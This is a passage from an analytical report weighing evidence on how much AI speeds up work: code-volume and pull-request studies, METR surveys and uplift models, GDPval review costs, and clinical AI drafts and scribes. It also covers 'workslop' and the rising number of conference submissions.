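Epoch AI's study of the Codex code base applied a similar method to finished code. It covered 7,524 pull requests merged from April 2025 to June 2026 and focused on 41 core contributors. Epoch AI took the median of three AI models' estimates for each pull request, then added up each contributor's hours by day.

| Quarter | Days on which someone contributed | 12 hours or more of unaided work | 24 hours or more |
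|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 (partial) | 101 | 14.9% | 2.0% |
| July–September 2025 | 422 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| October–December 2025 | 578 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| January–March 2026 | 913 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| April–June 2026 (partial) | 844 | 25.1% | 8.2% |

The share of days with work that would have taken at least 24 hours unaided rose from 2% to 8.2% over the year. The 2% comes from only two days, so the change since late 2025 is better evidence. The 8.2% comes from about 69 days, enough that chance is unlikely to explain the rise.

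It is less certain that those days exceeded what a person could do by hand. The three models ranked the changes by size in much the same order, but for the median pull request the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. If the middle estimates are double the true figures, a day estimated at 24 hours of work contained only 12, which a determined engineer could manage without AI.

A constant error of this kind would not create a rising trend, but a change in how people work could. Epoch AI assigned work to days by commit date. If an engineer spends a week on a change that would take 30 hours by hand and commits everything on Friday, all 30 hours are counted on Friday. If more engineers worked this way in 2026, there would be more extreme days even if no one worked faster. Longer code for the same function could also raise the models' estimates.

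Epoch AI didn't measure how long the contributors worked, so its data can't provide a time savings factor. Like METR, it describes its estimates as an upper bound on time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built things differently. METR's person A looks very unusual by comparison. His average day represented 132 hours of unaided work, while about three quarters of the Codex contributors' days in the latest quarter represented less than 12. The difference is partly because transcripts include work that never reaches a shared code base.

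### What technical workers report

Surveys can cover work that leaves no transcript or commit. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, 129 academics and doctoral students, and 48 founders and managers. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median answers to three questions about the value of their work ranged from 1.4x to 2x.

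METR had expected the increase in speed to be larger than the increase in value because of task substitution. In its example, an academic spends four hours of a working week on a small website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. If AI makes no difference to the other 90% of the week, the overall speedup is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30, or 3.9x, although the website may hardly matter to the person's research. METR was surprised that the gap between speed and value wasn't larger.

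The medians are fairly close to what a simple calculation gives. If a person spends half their hours on work that AI makes five times as fast, the overall speedup is 3x, the gain in value under the square-root rule is 2.2x, and the gain on the old work is 1.7x. The answers are therefore roughly consistent with each other, but they could all still be too high.

The wording of the questions noticeably affected the answers. One question asked how many months the respondent would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's. Another asked what fraction of that value they would have produced without it. Someone who answers "two months" to the first should answer "half" to the second, but METR found that the two sets of answers differed meaningfully.

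METR also looked closely at seven people who had reported a tenfold or greater gain in value on at least two questions. It could find public output for only two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. These cases are weak evidence about the typical respondent, but they show that people can badly misjudge value as well as speed.

The sample is another weakness. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those who did may have had unusually strong views about AI. About 70% of respondents received payment, averaging $200. Respondents also had little reason to subtract the time colleagues spent reviewing their work.

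METR also asked one of the value questions about other years. The median estimate of the gain was 1.3x for March 2025 and 2x for March 2026, and the median forecast for March 2027 was 2.5x. Respondents gave the 2025 figure from memory, and METR's first trial, from about the same period, found that AI slowed experienced developers down.

### Inferring productivity from the amount of code

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 of its research staff, the median respondent estimated a fourfold gain in output, and Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

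Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, argued in July 2026 that the eightfold rise nevertheless implies a large gain. He wanted to estimate "researcher uplift", which is 2x if AI helps as much as doubling the speed of everything researchers do. His simplest model is:

U = M^β

U is the uplift, M is the increase in code, and β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. The model assumes that AI helps only with code. With M = 8 and β = 0.5, the uplift is the square root of 8, or about 2.83.

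This version assumes that researchers still spend half their time coding. They may not, so Kwa also used a more general model, in which σ measures how easily extra code can substitute for other research work:

U = [βg^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1)), where M = g^σ / U^(σ−1)

Here g is the increase in code per hour of coding. The table shows the solutions for M = 8.

| Substitution between code and other work (σ) | Increase in code per hour (g) | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift (U) |
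|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (difficult) | 23.3x | 17% | 2.75x |
| 1 (the simple model) | 8x | 50% | 2.83x |
| 2 (easy) | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91x |

The uplift hardly depends on whether the eightfold rise comes from very fast coding for a small part of the day or slower coding for most of it. Very fast coding leaves researchers much more time for other work. If they instead spend most of the day coding, they have given up other work, which they would do only if the extra code were valuable. Kwa then allowed for AI speeding up unimportant code more than important code, which lowered the uplift to between 2.33x and 2.66x. His own central estimate is about 2.5x.

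The result is much more sensitive to β, the share of their time that researchers used to spend coding. Kwa set it at one half, roughly the median of the values that people he asked found reasonable. In the simple model, the uplift is 1.9x if the share was 30% and 4.3x if it was 70%. The uplift is below 2x for any share under a third.

Kwa takes three other objections seriously. One is that AI may need more lines of code for the same function. In METR's first trial, ten developers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI. Adjusting for a middle value of 1.83 reduces Anthropic's eightfold rise to 4.4-fold and Kwa's estimate to between 1.84x and 2.08x. He doubts that AI's longer code explains much more than a factor of two, because code per person more than tripled between late 2025 and mid-2026, when AI was already writing most of it.

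Much of the extra code may also be barely useful, and researchers may write some of it because working with agents is fun. The model assumes that researchers divide their time to get the most research done. If they don't, the amount of code they choose to write is not evidence of its value.

Nate Rush, also of METR, finds an uplift of 2x plausible but thinks Kwa infers too much from a single measure. If AI's code is 1.5 times as long and about half of it has very little value, Rush estimates that the real increase is closer to 2.5-fold, which gives an uplift of 1.6x in the simple model. Rush's percentages are guesses too, but modest corrections like these are enough to overturn the conclusion.

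The 2.83x estimate could also be too low. If AI also made the rest of the researchers' work 1.3 times as productive, the simple model would give 3.2x. But supervision could take time that researchers once spent on thinking and experiments. Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck. If extra review displaced a fifth of the other work, the 2.83x would fall to 2.5x.

Anthropic judged in April that AI fell "well short" of doubling the pace of the company's progress. This doesn't necessarily contradict Kwa, because progress in AI also depends on computing power. He cites a formula from Ryan Greenblatt in which a 2.83x uplift for researchers speeds up progress by only 1.77x.

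Anthropic has since published a much higher figure in its amended share prospectus, which put average daily code per engineer in the third quarter of 2026 at more than 45 times the 2024 level, according to Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026). Claude wrote over 90% of the code contributions in September. The two figures may not be fully comparable, because the prospectus describes code contributed and the earlier figure describes code merged.

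Kwa's simple model converts a 45-fold increase in code into an uplift of 6.7x, more than double its result for the previous quarter. His earlier estimate, based on an 8-fold increase, was stable only because 8 is close to e² (about 7.4), where the effect of the ease of substitution (σ) nearly cancels out. For a 45-fold increase, the general model gives 3.7x if substitution is difficult (σ = 0.5) and 12.2x if it is easy (σ = 2), so the amount of code has become a poorer guide to productivity as it has grown.

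People also can't be reviewing all this code the way they did before. If an engineer spent a tenth of the day on review in 2024, reading eight times as much code at the same pace would fill 80% of the day. Reading 45 times as much would take four and a half working days every day. Anthropic has an automated reviewer check proposed changes for bugs and security flaws before they merge. In a retrospective test, the company found that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai service.

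## Checking AI work outside software development

People have to do more of the checking by reading and thinking when AI writes a legal memo or a reply to a patient, because they can't test it by running it, as developers can with code. Research on how long this takes includes benchmarks of professional tasks, studies of clinicians' daily paperwork and surveys of office workers.

### How a 90-fold speedup becomes 1.12

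In OpenAI's GDPval study, GPT-5 worked 90 times as fast as the experts, counting only the model's own time. Patwardhan and colleagues then added the time for review and rework in the break-even calculation described earlier.

The 404 minutes for unaided work in that calculation comes from the experts who wrote the tasks, who said how long the work takes in real life. Other experts in the same occupation checked and corrected those times. The 109 minutes for review comes from monitoring software that recorded how long graders took the first time they graded each task.

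| What the calculation counts for GPT-5 | Minutes per task | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| The model's time alone | About 4.5 | 90x |
| One try, a review, and redoing failures by hand | About 360 | 1.12x |
| Repeated tries, with a review each time | About 291 | 1.39x |

In the middle row, reviewing GPT-5's work takes the expert 109 minutes. That work beat the human expert's 39% of the time, so a 61% chance of having to redo a 404-minute task adds 246 minutes on average. The expert saves an average of 44 minutes out of 404. The cost advantage also shrinks when review and rework are included, from 474 times cheaper to 1.18 times with one try and 1.63 times with repeated tries.

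A faster model would hardly help, since GPT-5's single-try speedup would have been only 1.14 even if it had answered instantly. Raising the win rate to 80% would help much more, giving a speedup of about 2.1. But as long as each review takes 109 minutes, the speedup can't exceed 3.7, even with an instant model that never fails.

The 109-minute review time is probably too high for ordinary work. The graders compared at least two unlabelled deliverables and wrote detailed reasons for their choice, while a manager who receives a single draft just has to decide whether to use it. Halving the review time would raise GPT-5's single-try speedup to 1.32.

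The figure of 404 minutes (6.7 hours) for unaided work is also uncertain. In the paper's summary statistics, the same 220 tasks have a mean time of 9.5 hours and a median of 5. For a five-hour task with the same review time and win rate, the speedup is 1.01, which is almost no gain. The speedup on real five-hour tasks may be somewhat higher, because they should be quicker to review than longer ones.

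Patwardhan and colleagues also left out the time people spend reviewing each other's work, which makes AI look worse. But they didn't count the consequences of serious mistakes either, which makes AI look better. Other experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's losing deliverables as catastrophic, a category that includes wrong diagnoses and recommending fraud. If the reviewer missed one of those, the damage could far outweigh the 44 minutes saved.

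One of their experiments suggests that the missing direction time, which includes the time someone spends writing a detailed prompt, matters too. When they cut the prompts to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the context.

### Experts timed with and without AI

*Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026) timed experts doing the same 220 tasks, both alone and with newer AI models. Its main purpose was to measure how much economic value AI produces per unit of energy. On a weighted average, the experts took about 23% less time with AI, a speedup of 1.3. These timings are a more direct measurement than GDPval's formula because they include prompting, monitoring, review, correction and waiting.

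AI assistance doesn't seem to have made the experts' work worse. An autonomous system running the model GLM 5.2 matched or beat the AI-assisted deliverables about half as often as it did the unaided ones. But another AI model made those judgements, and it agreed with human experts on only 23 of 32 comparisons.

Different people did the tasks with and without AI, so some of the 23% saving could reflect differences between the two groups. The experts used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 through a chat website, which is closer to working with an assistant than to handing a task to an agent. The total time includes waiting, so the saving in active time could be larger.

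In the same paper, Zeinali and colleagues estimate that GLM 5.2, working alone, saved an average of 1.64 expert hours per task. They subtracted the system's running time from the expert's time whenever the output won or tied, and counted no time for a person to check it. Subtracting GDPval's 109-minute review from every task would turn the saving into an average loss of about 11 minutes. The two studies timed different people and weighted the tasks differently, so the 11-minute figure means little, but review clearly takes long enough to matter when estimating time saved.

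Like *Joules-to-GDP*, two other 2026 studies of office and professional work didn't time people checking an agent's work in an actual office, law firm or customer-service team, so none of the three can supply a value for review time in those jobs. *OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (2026) paid 20 people to do long office tasks without a language model and averaged the two fastest acceptable times for each task. Wan and Hatgis-Kessell (2026), in *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, used simulations to estimate that current models could save substantial time on at least half of workers' tasks in 47% of US occupations.

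### Drafted replies to patients

Hospitals have timed clinicians using AI in their real jobs. The AI systems in these studies are drafting tools more than agents, since they write one text and stop. They are still useful for studying review because clinicians don't have to direct them and seldom wait for them.

In 2023, an AI system at UC San Diego Health drafted replies to patients' messages, usually within a minute of receiving them. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) analysed 10,679 replies by 122 physicians. Fifty-two had volunteered to receive drafts and were randomly assigned to start either immediately or three weeks later. The other 70 worked without drafts throughout.

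With AI drafts, physicians took 21.8% longer between opening a message and starting a reply. Their writing time fell by 5.9%, which could easily be due to chance, and their replies became 17.9% longer. Before they had drafts, these physicians typically spent about 26 seconds reading a message and 70 seconds replying, so the changes amount to about six more seconds of reading and four fewer of writing.

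One of the paper's examples shows why the drafts saved so little time. A patient wrote about knee and elbow pain, and the draft suggested considering an X-ray or physical therapy for the elbow. The physician kept the opening sentence about the knee, deleted nearly everything else, and wrote that X-rays probably wouldn't show much and that an examination should come first. The physician had to work out that answer even with the draft, and also had to read 103 extra words.

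Results outside software development are similar. *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (Garcia, Ma and colleagues, 2024) covered 162 clinicians, who used about 20% of the drafts. Physician's Weekly reports that their reading, writing and overall reply times didn't change. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* reports that clinicians at a hospital in a non-English-speaking country used 58% of the drafts. They wrote faster when a draft suited them but took longer to start replying, and their total time was about the same.

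A New York health system did find faster replies to patients with AI drafts. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports that 75 staff started from the draft 19.4% of the time between October 2023 and August 2024. NYU's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* puts the median response time at 331 seconds with a draft and 355 without.

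But staff also had to glance at the drafts they didn't use. There were about four of these for every draft used, so the 24 seconds saved would be lost if each unused draft took about six seconds to read and dismiss. Six seconds is roughly the extra reading time in San Diego. The system also wrote drafts for the 80% of messages that nobody answered, and staff may have chosen to use drafts for messages that were easy to answer anyway.

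Clinicians often feel that the drafts help, even where the logs show no time saved. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI drafts published from 2023 to 2025. In live trials, clinicians used few drafts and edited nearly all of the ones they used. Measured time savings were inconsistent, yet many clinicians thought their burden had fallen. They may have been right that the work took less effort but wrong that it took less time, as may some developers in METR's first trial.

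Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a larger study of 146,000 conversations with patients. The researchers compared AI drafts with what physicians would write and estimated how much editing the drafts would need. Despite the headline, they haven't yet measured how long the editing takes. Adapting the AI to individual physicians cut the estimated editing by 26%.

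In one of Dartmouth's examples, a 32-year-old woman taking a reflux drug complained of constant nausea. The AI's draft said the medication might require changes in diet. A physician instead asked whether she could be pregnant. The draft had no obvious errors, so a physician who only proofread it would have approved it.

### Notes written by AI scribes

AI scribes have saved clinicians some time. A scribe records the consultation and drafts the clinical note, which the clinician then reviews and edits. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, Lukac, Turner and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 238 UCLA physicians to one of two scribes, or to neither, for two months from November 2024. Physicians with Nabla spent 9.5% less time on notes than those with no scribe. Those with Microsoft's DAX spent 1.7% less, which was not a significant difference.

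According to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*, users of Nabla, an AI scribe, spent 41 seconds less on the average note than before the trial. The control group, which had no scribe, spent 18 seconds less. That leaves 23 seconds attributable to the scribe, so a before-and-after comparison without a control group would have made the effect look nearly twice as large.

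Physicians used Nabla in only 29.5% of visits. If the whole saving came from those visits, it was about 78 seconds per scribed note. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*, an observational study, estimated a similar saving of 73 seconds per patient.

The other randomized trial gave 66 practitioners in two US states an AI scribe at different times over 24 weeks. With the scribe, they spent about 22 minutes (0.36 hours) less a day on notes, according to Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial*. Their work outside normal hours also fell by half an hour a day, but this drop was no longer statistically significant when the researchers removed the most extreme 3% of days.

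The largest study, a nonrandomized one published in JAMA in April 2026, compared more than 1,800 scribe users with 6,770 colleagues at five health systems, according to Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use*. *Ambient scribe in general practice* was much smaller but gives a better view of what happens during consultations, because outside observers timed them before and after doctors got a scribe.

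| Setting | Design | Less time on notes | Wider effect | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCLA, Nabla | Randomized | 23 seconds per note | Possible fall in burnout | UCLA Health |
| Clinics in two states | Randomized | 22 minutes a day | Less after-hours work, but a fragile result | Consultant360 |
| Five health systems | Observational | 16 minutes per eight-hour day | 13 minutes less in the record system, no change after hours | Mass General Brigham |
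| General practice | Before and after | 43 seconds per consultation | Consultations no shorter | *Ambient scribe in general practice* |

At 20 patients a day, 23 seconds per note comes to about eight minutes, so the savings run from eight to 22 minutes a day. Scribe users in the JAMA study saved 16 minutes on notes but only 13 in the record system as a whole. The Medical Republic's *Not much time saved by AI scribes, large study finds* quotes the researchers as suggesting that some of the saved time may go to other work, such as checking documentation for accuracy or answering messages. Clinicians who used the scribe in more than half of their visits saved three times as much time on notes as the average user. These clinicians, only 32% of users, chose to use it that often, so the tool may simply have suited their work better.

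AI scribes probably do better than AI message drafts because the clinician was present at the conversation and can check the note against a fresh memory. To check a drafted reply to a patient, the clinician must first solve the medical problem. A note also replaces more typing, over four minutes' worth in the UCLA trial compared with about 70 seconds for a reply in San Diego.

Clinicians still need to check the notes. UCLA physicians said that the notes "occasionally" contained clinically significant inaccuracies, most often omissions and wrong pronouns. In another comparison, clinicians' own notes scored higher than those from 11 AI scribes on every quality measured, according to MDLinx's *AI scribes hit the ‘modest savings’ chapter* (2026). Omissions are hard to catch by reading, because a note with a missing symptom looks complete. If the clinician misses one, whoever sees the patient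 next has to spend time fixing it.

### Work passed on to colleagues

The same shift happens in offices when someone sends a colleague AI-made work without checking it. Researchers at Stanford and the coaching company BetterUp call this "workslop", content that "appears polished but lacks real substance" (Axios, *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds*, 2025). They surveyed 1,150 full-time US desk workers in August and September 2025. According to BetterUp, 40% had received workslop in the previous month, and they spent an average of 1 hour and 51 minutes dealing with each case.

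Respondents thought this was about 20 minutes longer than the sender would have needed to do the work properly. If they were right, the sender could have done it in roughly an hour and a half, and the organisation lost 20 minutes plus the time the sender spent on the AI version, though the sender may well have recorded a time saving.

All of these numbers are respondents' recollections or guesses. Respondents had to judge whether a colleague had used AI, remember how long they spent on the result, and estimate how long the colleague would have taken without AI. METR's first trial suggests that people are poor at that last estimate even for their own work.

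The answers are also hard to reconcile. The Decoder reports that respondents classed 15.4% of the work content they received as workslop, and that the researchers estimated the cost at $186 per employee per month. Someone who receives ten documents a day would get about 31 pieces of workslop in a 20-day month and, at 1 hour and 51 minutes each, spend about 57 hours on them. But $186 pays for less than four hours at $50 an hour. Perhaps respondents counted every thin email in the 15.4% but remembered only the worst cases when they estimated the time.

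BetterUp's figure of over $9 million a year for a company of 10,000 has a similar problem. A cost of $186 a month for every employee would total about $22 million a year. The total is close to $9 million only if the cost applies to roughly 40% of employees, the share who had received any workslop. BetterUp also sells a platform that it presents as a remedy.

The survey is reasonable evidence that many people receive poor AI-made work and resent the time it takes. It can't show whether AI saves offices time overall, because its questions were about the failures. When an AI-assisted report is good, colleagues may not notice that AI was involved.

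### Twice as many papers to review

Academic conferences, like curl's maintainers, have to review work from people they don't employ. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 submissions for each of its previous two editions. In November 2026, its public *STOC 2027 Submissions* page listed 1,665. If each paper gets three reviews, reviewers will have to write about 5,000 instead of 2,400.

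*STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), by the conference's programme committee, argues that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. For 2027, as an experiment, the new rules limit each author to five papers. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names, and each must include a video in which an author explains the work. Both authors and reviewers may use AI.

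The video moves some of the burden back to the author. A reviewer can tell fairly quickly whether the author understands the argument, but still has to check the proof. Public names presumably discourage careless submissions, since colleagues can see who made them.

AI probably explains much of the rise, because the number doubled after two editions at about the same level. But the list doesn't show how many authors used AI or how much they used it. More researchers entering the field and more resubmissions of rejected papers could also have contributed. If anything, the new rules should have held the number down.

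Some of the extra papers may be good. Feige (2026), in *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences*, writes that work done almost entirely by AI, and as good as papers at the major conferences, is becoming more common. Good papers need a full review, so they could take more of reviewers' time than bad ones, as curl's accurate security reports did. Feige also expects AI to make reviewing faster and better, but he gives no reviewing times to support this.

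Machine-learning conferences have tried other limits. In its 2026 track for position papers, NeurIPS found so many submissions that appeared to break its rules on AI-generated text that it could no longer rely on authors' declarations. It now audits how authors produced papers that show significant AI involvement. For 2027, ICLR allows each author up to 20 papers, but only one if the author has never published at a major conference in the field. This protects reviewers mainly by restricting newcomers, including those who have more than one good paper to submit.
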